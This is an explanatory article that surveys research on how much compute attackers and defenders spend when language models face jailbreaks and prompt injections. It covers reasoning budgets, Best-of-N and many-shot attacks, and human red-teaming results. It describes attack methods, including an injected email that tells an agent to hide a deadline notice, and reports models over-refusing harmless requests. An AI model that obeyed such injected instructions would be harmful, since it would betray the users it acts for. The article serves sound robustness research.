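# Attacker Compute Versus Defender Inference Compute in AI Robustness

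## What do attackers and defenders spend, and how can the two be compared?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token takes computation. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation its developer uses to train it. A reasoning model writes out some working before it answers. For example, it may write down the partial products of a long multiplication before stating the result. The model's reasoning budget is the amount of working that a developer or user allows.

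*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) reported that two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, became harder to attack in many settings just by reasoning for longer. If this is right, a defender can gain some security on each answer by using more compute. But an attacker can also use more compute, on extra attempts, longer prompts or a better search, so comparing the two means measuring how much extra compute one side needs to offset an increase by the other.

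Most of the attacks in this literature are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its rules forbid, for instance by asking for a phishing email as part of a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads on its user's behalf. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a spoofed marketing email contains instructions to mark a deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary.

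The attack success rate is the share of targets on which the attacker gets the outcome it wants, and it means little without the number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in attacking AI agents, after which the organisers replayed successful prompts against 19 models. One query broke policy on 20% to 60% of the test behaviours, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. Some studies instead divide successes by attempts. Dziemian and colleagues do this and report rates of 0.5% for the most robust of 13 models and 8.5% for the weakest. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 200 attempts to succeed against the strongest model and about 12 against the weakest.

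Attackers also differ in what they can see. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read replies, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output; anyone who downloads an open model and tunes a string of characters against it is in this position. (The US standards institute's taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sets the bar for "white-box" higher, at full knowledge of the system including its training data, and has a "gray-box" range in between.)

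An attack can be static or adaptive whatever access the attacker has. A static attack is fixed in advance and sent unchanged to every model, such as a prompt filled with examples of a model complying. An adaptive attack changes in response to the particular defence. For example, an attacking model can rewrite its request based on each refusal, which requires no access to the target's weights.

### Why inference compute looked promising

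In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Many defences followed, but Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers often published defences they had tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. Zaremba and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said in 2024, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

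Making a model larger does not reliably make it harder to attack, although size has helped with nearly everything else. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on classifiers built from the Pythia family of open models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with about 124 million. On a task of comparing word lengths, size made no visible difference. Results for jailbreaks are about as mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects earlier results in which larger models can be jailbroken with fewer in-context examples, others in which larger models trained on human feedback resist human testers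 better, and one that shows no relation to size between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked examples, works, but it requires some idea of the attacks to come. Longer reasoning doesn't. It also makes models better at mathematics, and Zaremba and colleagues increased it without telling the models anything about the attack. It is unclear how general the benefit is. In the contest reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reasoning brought a marginal improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one in o3-mini. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra inference compute mostly helps models that are already robust. Settling this requires measuring what both sides spend, which studies do in many different ways.

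### Units of spending

| Unit | Whose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens, or an effort setting | Defender | Model size; a setting has no fixed number of tokens |
| Adversarial-training compute | Defender | The cost of answering queries afterwards |
| Prompt tokens | Attacker | The work of composing the prompt |
| Queries to the target | Attacker | Length of each reply; any helper model |
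| Optimisation steps | Attacker | How many passes through the model each step takes |
| Injected passages on a page | Attacker | Getting a model to read the page |
| Human attempts or hours | Attacker | Differences in skill |
| FLOPs | Either | Rate limits, bans, human effort |
| Money | Either | Subsidised prices; unpaid labour |

In a single study, Zaremba and colleagues use five of the units for attacker spending, but measure the defender's spending only as reasoning compute. They also vary "soft tokens", which are arbitrary vectors fed directly into the network. Ordinary customers could not submit these.

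An obvious way to compare attackers' and defenders' computation is to convert both to floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) uses a standard approximation in which one forward pass of a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs, and the backward pass that computes gradients takes about twice as many. An ordinary query uses the computation needed for the target model's reply, perhaps 250 tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient, a white-box search that improves a short string appended to the request, computes a gradient and then tests 128 candidate strings at each step. The paper counts each step as 131 passes over roughly 100 tokens, so one step uses about fifty times as much of the target's computation as one query.

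The conversion to FLOPs is possible and informative, but it is less clear that it measures what an attacker cares about. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object that attacks using equal FLOPs can involve very different exposure to the target. Queries to a commercial service run into rate limits and abuse detection, and enough of them can get the attacker's account closed, whereas gradient steps on a private copy of a model attract no attention. Outsiders also cannot know how many FLOPs a closed model uses to produce a reply. He, Wen and colleagues instead count calls to the target, and separately record calls to the attacker's own model. They concede that counting target calls leaves out token use, prices and the labour of writing attack templates by hand.

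The FLOP counts also include the judge, a model that reads each reply and decides whether the attack worked. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, the judge reads about 2,000 tokens each time, so it uses most of the compute in a simple template attack when the target is the same size as the judge. A person who can see at a glance that the attack has worked doesn't need that compute.

The defender uses reasoning tokens on every query, hostile or not. Depending on the billing, the attacker may pay for the tokens used on their own queries.

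Human effort cannot be converted into the other units, and it may be the most realistic of them. Forty testers attacking o1-preview for Zaremba and colleagues needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. Monetary figures are sometimes available. The 2025 contest had a prize pool of $171,800 and produced over 62,000 successful attacks, or less than three dollars per success, though prizes are a poor guide to what the participants' time would have cost.

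### The exchange rate

Let A(D, s) be the attacker budget needed to reach success rate s when the defender spends D on each answer. If the defender moves from D₁ to D₂, the exchange rate is the factor by which the attacker's budget must grow to keep the same success rate, A(D₂, s) / A(D₁, s). The exchange slope expresses this on logarithmic scales:

slope = ∂ log A(D, s) / ∂ log D ≈ log(A₂/A₁) / log(D₂/D₁)

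The slope is roughly the percentage by which the attacker's budget must rise for each 1% that the defender adds. At a slope of 1 the two budgets grow at the same rate, while above 1 the attacker's must grow faster than the defender's, and below 1 more slowly. Howe and colleagues interpret their curves this way, holding attack success at 2%, but the defender in their study uses compute for adversarial training, so D there is training compute.

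In a hypothetical example, a defender raises its reasoning budget from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens per answer. Before the increase, the attacker needed 100 queries.

| Queries now needed | Slope, counted in queries | Slope, counted in reasoning tokens triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is there because the slope depends on the unit used to measure the attacker's spending. In the first row, the attacker goes from 100 queries of 1,000 tokens to 200 queries of 4,000, an eightfold rise in tokens for a fourfold rise in D, which gives a slope of 1.5. When the tokens counted for each query grow in proportion to the defender's reasoning, the slope is always exactly one higher than it is in queries. Even if the extra reasoning did nothing for security and 100 queries still sufficed, the slope in tokens would be 1, and the attacker's spending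 would appear to rise as fast as the defender's. FLOP counts that include the target's own passes, such as Ehghaghi and colleagues', have the same property. The token figure is fair for an attacker who pays by the token, but wrong for prompt injection, where the victim pays for the reasoning.

A also depends on the attack. Strictly, it should be the smallest budget with which any attack reaches s, but nobody has tried every attack, so any measured value is an upper bound. The attack that needs the smallest budget can also change with s. Against one small Llama model, He and colleagues found that a method that grows a tree of candidate prompts succeeded 60.5% of the time with five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which sends random variants of the request until one works. By 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. For some values of s, no finite budget may be enough. *Systematic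 Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes an attack's success as a curve that levels off as the attacker's compute grows, so A is infinite for that attack when s is above the plateau.

The slope is a local measure, so it would be unwise to extrapolate it far past the data. It can even be negative. Zaremba and colleagues saw some attacks succeed more often as reasoning rose from a very low level, apparently because the model had been reasoning too little to follow the attacker's instructions. In conventional cybersecurity, extra investment tends to favour the attacker when both sides spend little and the defender when both spend a lot, according to work by Garfinkel and Dafoe summarised in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). The threshold for a defence to gain ground is a slope of 1 only if the two budgets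 grow in proportion. Canale makes this point about the effort of aligning a model relative to its size, but the same reasoning applies here. If attackers' resources were growing as the square of defenders', a defence would need a slope above 2.

### Level, slope and total bill

Arguments about who is winning often run together three questions: who pays less now, whose burden grows faster, and who pays more in all.

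The level determines which side spends less now. In the bottom row of the invented example, the slope is 2, which strongly favours the defender, but the attacker still needs only 1,600 queries, which a script can send in an afternoon. A defence with a slope of 0.5 that starts from a billion queries would be much better. Older branches of security routinely measure levels as "work factor", the effort an adversary must expend to break a system, and Ehghaghi and colleagues would like language-model evaluations to do the same.

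The slope shows whose burden grows faster, so it is more useful for judging the future than the present. The slope and the present balance can favor opposite sides, as they did for Howe and colleagues, who separate the slope for a given model from the position of the whole curve, which moves as models get larger.

Comparing total compute gives a different result again, because a defender usually cannot tell in advance which queries are hostile and so reasons longer on all of them. Suppose the invented defender answers a million queries a day. Its extra 3,000 tokens per answer add up to 3 billion tokens daily, while the attacker in the bottom row triggers 6.4 million tokens once. Not all of the defender's 3 billion should count as security spending, since longer reasoning also tends to give honest users better answers, but the defender's total would still be much larger even if a large share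 were excluded. The difference in monetary cost depends on prices and on the alternatives to reasoning, which come up later.

Reusing attacks shifts the balance further in the attacker's favour. If m people use the same attack, each person's share of the compute spent finding it is only A/m. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) measures attacks in total FLOPs and acknowledges that, by this measure, a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero. Reusable attacks are common enough for this to matter. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that transferred to 21 of their 41 test behaviours and to several model families. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested.

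Jailbreaks are becoming harder to find, at least in some cases. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. How much protection this provides depends on how many times people can use the jailbreak before the developer notices and blocks it.

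## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Longer reasoning usually helps a model resist attacks that try to make it break a clear rule, such as an instruction to ignore part of its input. It has helped much less with harmful requests where the rule is open to interpretation, and some newer models become easier to attack when they reason. Zaremba and colleagues produced the first evidence in January 2025, and later studies have mostly tested how far their result extends.

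### Sums with an untrusted span

Many of the experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini used arithmetic. The prompt told the model to ignore any text inside a marked span, then gave the span, then asked a question such as "What is 74 + 98?" The attacker could write anything inside the span except its closing tag. Some questions involved adding or multiplying two-digit numbers, and others were harder problems from a public dataset called MATH. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven.

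Arithmetic doesn't need protecting from attackers in practice, but anyone can check whether the model answered 42, and the rule is unambiguous. A model that gives the attacker's answer has failed to apply an instruction it was given.

One attack, called many-shot, fills the span with solved problems that all end in the attacker's preferred answer. This attack is static, and its budget is the number of tokens in the span. The other attack is adaptive. A language model writes a message for the span, reads a description of how the target responded, and tries again, up to 25 times. The language model had no prescribed strategy, and in one message it claimed that a system error had temporarily set every answer to 42.

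The target's reasoning sometimes shows how the defence works. In one many-shot example, with 22 solved problems in the span, the model had to multiply 66 by 53. It wrote that the earlier answers all seemed to be 42, considered answering 42 too, returned to the instruction to ignore the span, and calculated 3,498. A model with a very small reasoning budget might have stopped before returning to the instruction.

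Zaremba and colleagues present the results as maps, with the defender's reasoning compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the attacker's budget on the vertical axis, and colour showing the attack success rate. Each row shows the effect of extra reasoning against a fixed attacker budget, and each column shows the effect of a bigger attacker budget against a fixed amount of reasoning. A line joining points of the same colour is the curve A(D, s) from the previous section. If it climbs steeply to the right, the attacker needs a much larger budget to keep the same success rate as the defender reasons for longer. Some cells are grey because the researchers had too few samples at some reasoning lengths, since they could request more reasoning but couldn't fix its exact length.

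On the many-shot maps, a longer span raised the attacker's success, but for any fixed span, success fell towards zero as the defender reasoned more. The maps for the attacking model show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Their horizontal axis shows the defender's total compute over a whole run of tries, which ends at the first success or after 25 failures. A run with 25 failures probably uses more compute than one that succeeds on the first try, even if the defender reasons for the same time on each try. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on those maps may therefore come from how compute is counted.

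The early rise in attack success described in the previous section appears on several maps. One attack, for example, tries to make the model give seven times the right answer. The model has to solve the problem and then multiply, which it can't do with almost no reasoning. A little more reasoning lets it carry out the attacker's request, and more still lets it work out that it shouldn't. A test that covered only small amounts of reasoning would suggest that reasoning makes models less secure.

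### Web pages and known jailbreaks

The next test was closer to real use. The researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer, but added instructions to the page telling the model to output the word "COMPROMISED". They measured the attacker's budget by the number of injected passages. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. In a more complex version, the model received a series of pages with the attack in the last one, and the success rate again approached zero once the model reasoned enough. Raising the number of injections from 1 to 256 made little difference in this version, possibly because other messages came between the poisoned page and the final answer. That suggests the attack was weak, so the result is little evidence of how well a better injection would work.

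To test jailbreaks, the researchers combined 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers. The score for each request is the average harmlessness of the worst tenth of the replies, which is three or four of the 35. This approximates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best on each request. The models' scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. However, the jailbreaks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could revise them did much better, as described below.

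The study also covers white-box attacks with optimised vectors, attacks with altered images, and attempts to make the model reason too little or uselessly. Later sections discuss these.

### Forty human testers

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort. The testers did not know which level they faced, the levels came in random order, and different testers rotated through the batches. They tried to get the model to produce erotic or extremist content, or to help with illegal acts or self-harm, and expert judges decided whether a reply broke the policy. Testing continued until each level had 20 distinct successful prompts. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

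| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level is clearly the weakest, but robustness doesn't rise steadily across the other levels. Attempts per success barely change between levels 2 and 4, and transfer barely changes between levels 3 and 5. The samples are also small. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, an average over 20 successes would have a standard error of about 2.3 attempts at the lowest level and 4.9 at the highest. The increase from 11.0 to 22.6 attempts is then about two standard errors, which is decent evidence that robustness improves but poor evidence of how much.

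Some of the fall from 36% to 19% in the transfer figures may also have occurred because the prompts tried on the lowest reasoning level were stronger. They had all worked against a model that reasoned for longer, while the prompts tried on the highest level had all worked against one that reasoned less.

Over the whole range, the exchange rate in human attempts is 22.6 / 11.0, or about 2.1. This can't be converted into an exchange slope because the study labels its five effort levels without giving their FLOPs. The slope would be about 1 if the highest level used twice as much compute as the lowest, but about 0.3 if it used ten times as much. The published numbers fit either case, and the implications for a defender are quite different.

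### When the rule is unclear

More reasoning did not help the defending model when an attacking model tried to get harmful information from it. The attacker was given a topic from StrongREJECT and could word its requests in any way. It succeeded within a few tries at every level of defender reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to loopholes in the policy and to a mismatch between the policy and the automated grader. Many of the requests concern information with both harmful and harmless uses. An attacker's obvious first move is to remove the stated bad intent, and the model may then be following its policy correctly when it answers. The grader still compares the answer with the original harmful request and records a successful attack. In one case, the attacker asked how people in earlier years had plagiarised academic work without being caught. The model gave a general account,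 which the grader counted as help with wrongdoing, although the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

The many-shot attack worked less than 5% of the time on the original harmful requests and up to 25% of the time after the researchers put the requests into the past tense. Extra reasoning did not seem to make the attack less successful on the past-tense requests, and after reading samples, the researchers again concluded that the task was ambiguous.

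This explanation is plausible but also convenient for the hypothesis. A count of how many recorded successes really broke OpenAI's policy would make it easier to assess. The human test gives it some support, because expert judges rather than an automated grader decided which attacks succeeded, and more reasoning did seem to help. The study's clearest results come from tasks on which graders can hardly disagree: the sums, the web pages, and an internal test of one unambiguous rule from OpenAI's guidelines for its models.

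The distinction fits four conditions that Zaremba and colleagues consider necessary for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell instructions from data. There must be a security specification, a set of rules about what to allow and how to resolve conflicts. The model must know the specification, from its training or from the prompt. It must also be able to apply the specification to each case, including cases unlike anything in its training. The researchers claim that reasoning helps only with this last condition. They compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time to think but can't repair a badly written law.

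In the arithmetic problems, the prompt largely met the other conditions by marking the untrusted text and stating the rule. In the plagiarism question, it is unclear what the rule requires, so extra reasoning has little to apply. A third possibility, relevant to some of the newer results, is that a clear rule exists but the model has not learned it or does not recall it.

### Replication on open models

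Zaremba and colleagues worked with closed models and said little about how they lengthened the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families among others. They set the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing, using budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When the reasoning reaches the budget, the software inserts an end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer at once. If the model tries to finish early, the software inserts "Wait," to keep it reasoning. This controls reasoning length much more closely than an effort setting does, and anyone with the weights can do it.

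Wu and colleagues tested prompt injection with 500 prompts, each containing a main task and some data that ended with an unrelated instruction. In one, the task was to interpret a law on corporate accounting, and the text about the law ended with a request to say what books are made of. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. In tests of prompt extraction, where a user tries to make the model reveal a secret in its instructions, QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with the least reasoning and about 80% with the most. Most of the other models also improved.

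On 450 harmful requests in 45 categories, the extra tokens made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B refused around 70% at every budget. Like Zaremba and colleagues, Wu and colleagues suggest that the requests are ambiguous. But the prompts in the injection and extraction tests stated the rule, for example by telling the model not to follow any instructions in the data. The prompts in the harmful-request test did not, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The flat result could mean that the rule was vague or that these models didn't know it well. Adding a written policy to the harmful requests would help to distinguish between these explanations.

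The comparison has two weaknesses. A model with a 100-token budget has to answer in the middle of a thought, which its training may not have prepared it for, so some of the improvement with larger budgets may come from no longer being cut off. The attacks were also mild. A request to say what books are made of is a distraction, and nobody had optimised it against the model.

Wu and colleagues varied only the defender's compute, so their curves don't directly show how much more compute an attacker would need to offset longer reasoning. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. When QwQ-32B's reasoning budget rose by a factor of 160, the success rate of prompt injection fell from about 65% to 25%. The average number of attempts per success would therefore rise from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.6, which gives a log-log slope of about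 0.2 for attempts against reasoning budget. For prompt extraction, the slope is about 0.14. These slopes indicate only the rough scale, since real attempts are not independent and some prompts nearly always work while others never do. Both slopes are still far below 1, so on this measure longer reasoning made the model harder to attack, but the number of attempts needed grew much more slowly than the reasoning budget.

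The results in this section apply to attackers who see only the final answer. A later section covers the quite different results Wu and colleagues found when the attacker could read the reasoning.

### Newer models and jailbreaks

By 2026, the results no longer follow one pattern. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tests a single jailbreak on several models at different reasoning settings. The jailbreak needs one query per harmful request, and the requests come from AdvBench, a standard collection.

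| Model | Reasoning setting | Attack success, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI, open weights) | None, low, medium, high | 98.7%, 91.2%, 6.9%, 0.2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | None, low, medium and high | 99.0%, 33.7%, about 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | All settings | 93.7% to 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | Off, on | 98.8%, 76.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (Alibaba) | Off, on | 43.5%, 95.2% |

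GPT-OSS-20B provides the strongest published evidence that longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. It used an average of 55 tokens at low effort, 484 at medium and 3,843 at high. The same rough calculation as for QwQ-32B gives a slope of about 1.2 between low and medium and 1.7 between medium and high, although the attack succeeded on only about one request in 500 at high effort. A larger version of the model resisted the attack every time at high effort.

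Some of the other rows are weaker evidence than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only about 120 reasoning tokens on these prompts at every effort setting, so its flat result doesn't show what longer reasoning would have done. *Safety Paradox* reports the same 99.0% for GPT-5 without reasoning as it does elsewhere for GPT-5 Chat, so the large first drop may come from comparing two different models. The rise from 33.7% to about 51.5% is harder to dismiss, because GPT-5 used nearly three times as many reasoning tokens at medium effort as at low.

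*Safety Paradox* credits the success of the GPT-OSS models to deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The models' reasoning did state rules that were not in the prompt. In terms of the four conditions, the training supplies knowledge of the specification, and a larger reasoning budget gives the model room to apply it. A model without that training might use the extra tokens to work out how to do what the user asked. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* similarly hypothesises that extra compute helps when a model can already recognise and follow its specification on attacked inputs, and that this is more likely when the parts of those inputs resemble its training data.

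The content of the reasoning also seems to matter. *RAPO* (2026) compared failed and successful attacks and found that a larger share of the reasoning was about safety when the model refused. This alone doesn't show that safety reasoning causes refusals, because a model that is already going to refuse is more likely to write about safety.

The same model can also do very well against one attack and badly against another. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports two attacks that worked on gpt-oss models more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that reasoning tended to make models slightly less safe on plain harmful requests, but helped against a stronger attack that supplies the start of the model's reply. Against that attack, GPT-OSS-120B complied with none of the AdvBench requests when it reasoned at length and 35.2%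 when it didn't. So even for the models that gain most from reasoning, the benefit against one attack may not extend to another.

### Does the reasoning change the decision?

A low attack success rate can also come from refusing too much. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models on 2,500 harmful requests, most of them written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless requests that looked suspicious. They cut the reasoning to a fraction of its natural length or extended it by blocking the marker that ends it. With more reasoning, three of the models tended to comply more with both kinds of request. GPT-OSS-20B complied less with the harmful requests but also refused more of the harmless ones. In a broader set of tests at normal settings, GPT-OSS-20B refused 41.7% of harmless requests, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS may therefore appear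 to have better judgement partly because it is more cautious.

Making the models reason past their natural stopping point changed little, perhaps because the outcome was mostly settled by then. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, before it had written anything about the request. The classifier scored 0.84 to 0.95 at predicting whether the model would refuse, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also stopped the reasoning a fifth of the way through and sampled several answers from that point. The answers agreed about as often as they would if 95% of the answers to a typical request had the same outcome. If the first fifth of the reasoning largely determines the outcome, the rest can't add much security.

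Prompt injection seems to be different, at least for one of the same models. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as banking and office work in which an AI agent encounters injected instructions. The researchers replayed each job up to the point where the agent read the injection, then ran the rest several times. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, 91% of the variation in outcomes was between situations rather than between repeated runs, so the agent's reaction was nearly fixed once it had read the injection. With reasoning, the figure fell to 62%. In the banking jobs, the first half of the reasoning settled only about 55% of what was still undecided. Reasoning therefore affects what the agent does on these tasks, which may partly explain why Wu and colleagues found an effect on injection but not on harmful requests.

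But reasoning can also make a model easier to attack. In the AgentDojo tests, it lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests compared reasoning with no reasoning (for Gemini, medium effort with no effort), so the success rate for these two models might rise at first and then fall as reasoning gets longer, as it did in the arithmetic tests. Nobody seems to have checked. Jia and colleagues also found that repeated runs had different outcomes in 28% of situations with reasoning, compared with 7% without it. An attacker who fails against a reasoning agent therefore has more reason to try the same attack again.

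One of the few tests on a recent commercial model found a small benefit from longer reasoning. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacking model to write injections, then used it without further training against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra at three effort levels. The test had 560 cases.

| Effort | Success, one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
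| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Going from low to high effort would raise the average number of attempts per success by about 10%. Yin and colleagues do not give the tokens used at each level, so we again cannot calculate the gain per token. The benefit also varied by task. On shopping tasks, the attacker's success rate within ten attempts fell from 38.3% at low effort to 28.9% at high effort. On the GitHub tasks, the only ones the attacker had trained on, it hardly changed, going from 62.8% to 61.1%.

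## How fast does attack success grow with repeated attempts?

The slopes calculated in the previous section for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-20B assume that every attempt has the same independent probability p of succeeding. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. An attack that works 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 460.

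Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show how wrong the assumption of independence can be. Anthropic's system card, the technical document released with the model, describes a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from the kind of public attack contest described earlier, using attacks that had worked on several models. The system card charts the attack success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

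| Attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent | Independent attempts with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1 |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 21 |

Independence is a fair approximation at ten attempts and a very bad one at a hundred. (VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives the same three figures but describes them as results from coding environments. The coding test in the system card is a different one, with a success rate of 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% for 200 when the model answered without extended reasoning. Independence would predict about 75% for 200, so it fails there too, even though that attacker could learn from its failures.)

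The main reason is probably that some targets are much harder than others. Early attempts break the easy ones, so later attempts face harder targets and succeed less often. For example, suppose each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time on 63% of the targets and never on the rest. The success rates would be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly the reported figures.

In that example, a thousand attempts would still break only 63% of the targets, a plateau like those in Wang and colleagues' curves. But the reported figures are also compatible with steady growth. The share of unbroken targets fell from 66.4% to 37% between ten and a hundred attempts, and if it fell by the same factor again, a thousand attempts would break about 79%. Three averages aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, which would take counts of successes for each target or a much longer series of attempts.

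### The Best-of-N law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The researchers randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of each request until the target model gave a harmful reply or they had tried 10,000 versions. The attack eventually worked on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they sent Claude each request once, unchanged, only 0.6% worked. Most of the successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 versions. On GPT-4o, those first 100 versions cost $9 for the whole set and worked on half the requests.

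These models are now old, but the shape of the curve is still the starting point for most work on repeated attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once most targets have been broken, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about 10^b. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, which imply a b of about 0.28 and a divisor of about 1.9. If attempts were independent, a tenfold increase would have eliminated almost all of the remaining failures. Many models had similar values of b, but a varied a lot.

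The researchers also used the law to predict the text success rate at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Averaged over text, image and audio attacks, the error was 4.6 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to attack, so they understated the risk. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly in the attacker's favour, and Llama 3 8B's fell faster than any power law. Claude 3 Opus's curve seemed to level off, but Hughes and colleagues attribute this to how they removed false positives by hand.

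This attack succeeds largely because of random variation in the prompts and the model's replies. Sending the unchanged request 500 times was far less effective than sending 500 altered versions, and when the researchers sent a successful version again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. A success often means that the attacker got lucky with a slightly favourable prompt, so blocking that exact prompt gives a developer little protection.

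### Longer prompts instead of more attempts

An attacker can also put the whole budget into one long prompt. In the jailbreak version of the many-shot attack, the examples are an invented conversation in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, published in 2024, measured how the probability P of a harmful reply changes with the number of examples n. They fitted

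−E[log P] = Cn^(−α) + K

where E is an average over questions and C, α and K are constants. The formula resembles the Best-of-N law, but P is the probability of success on a single try, and each added example raises it. If K is above zero, the average of log P levels off however long the prompt gets.

On several tasks, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. Larger models in the same family had a larger α, so they learned the pattern from fewer examples. Ordinary safety training and training on many-shot attacks both raised C but did not reduce α. The attacker therefore needed a longer prompt to reach a given probability, but each proportional increase in length still helped about as much as before.

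Raising C may be enough to stop many-shot attacks on a model with a short maximum prompt. If K is negligible and training multiplies C by some factor, the number of examples needed rises by that factor to the power 1/α, which can soon exceed the limit. However, Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with an unrelated jailbreak made shorter prompts work. Hughes and colleagues similarly reduced the number of attempts needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274 by putting many-shot examples in front of each altered request.

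In one test, warnings placed in the prompt before and after a 205-example attack worked better than training. They cut the attack's success rate on deceptive requests from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warnings affected honest users.

### Where the power law comes from

If each attempt on a given request has a fixed chance of success, the probability that every attempt fails should drop exponentially with the number of attempts. Under the Best-of-N law, the average of these probabilities across requests drops much more slowly, and the reason is not obvious at first.

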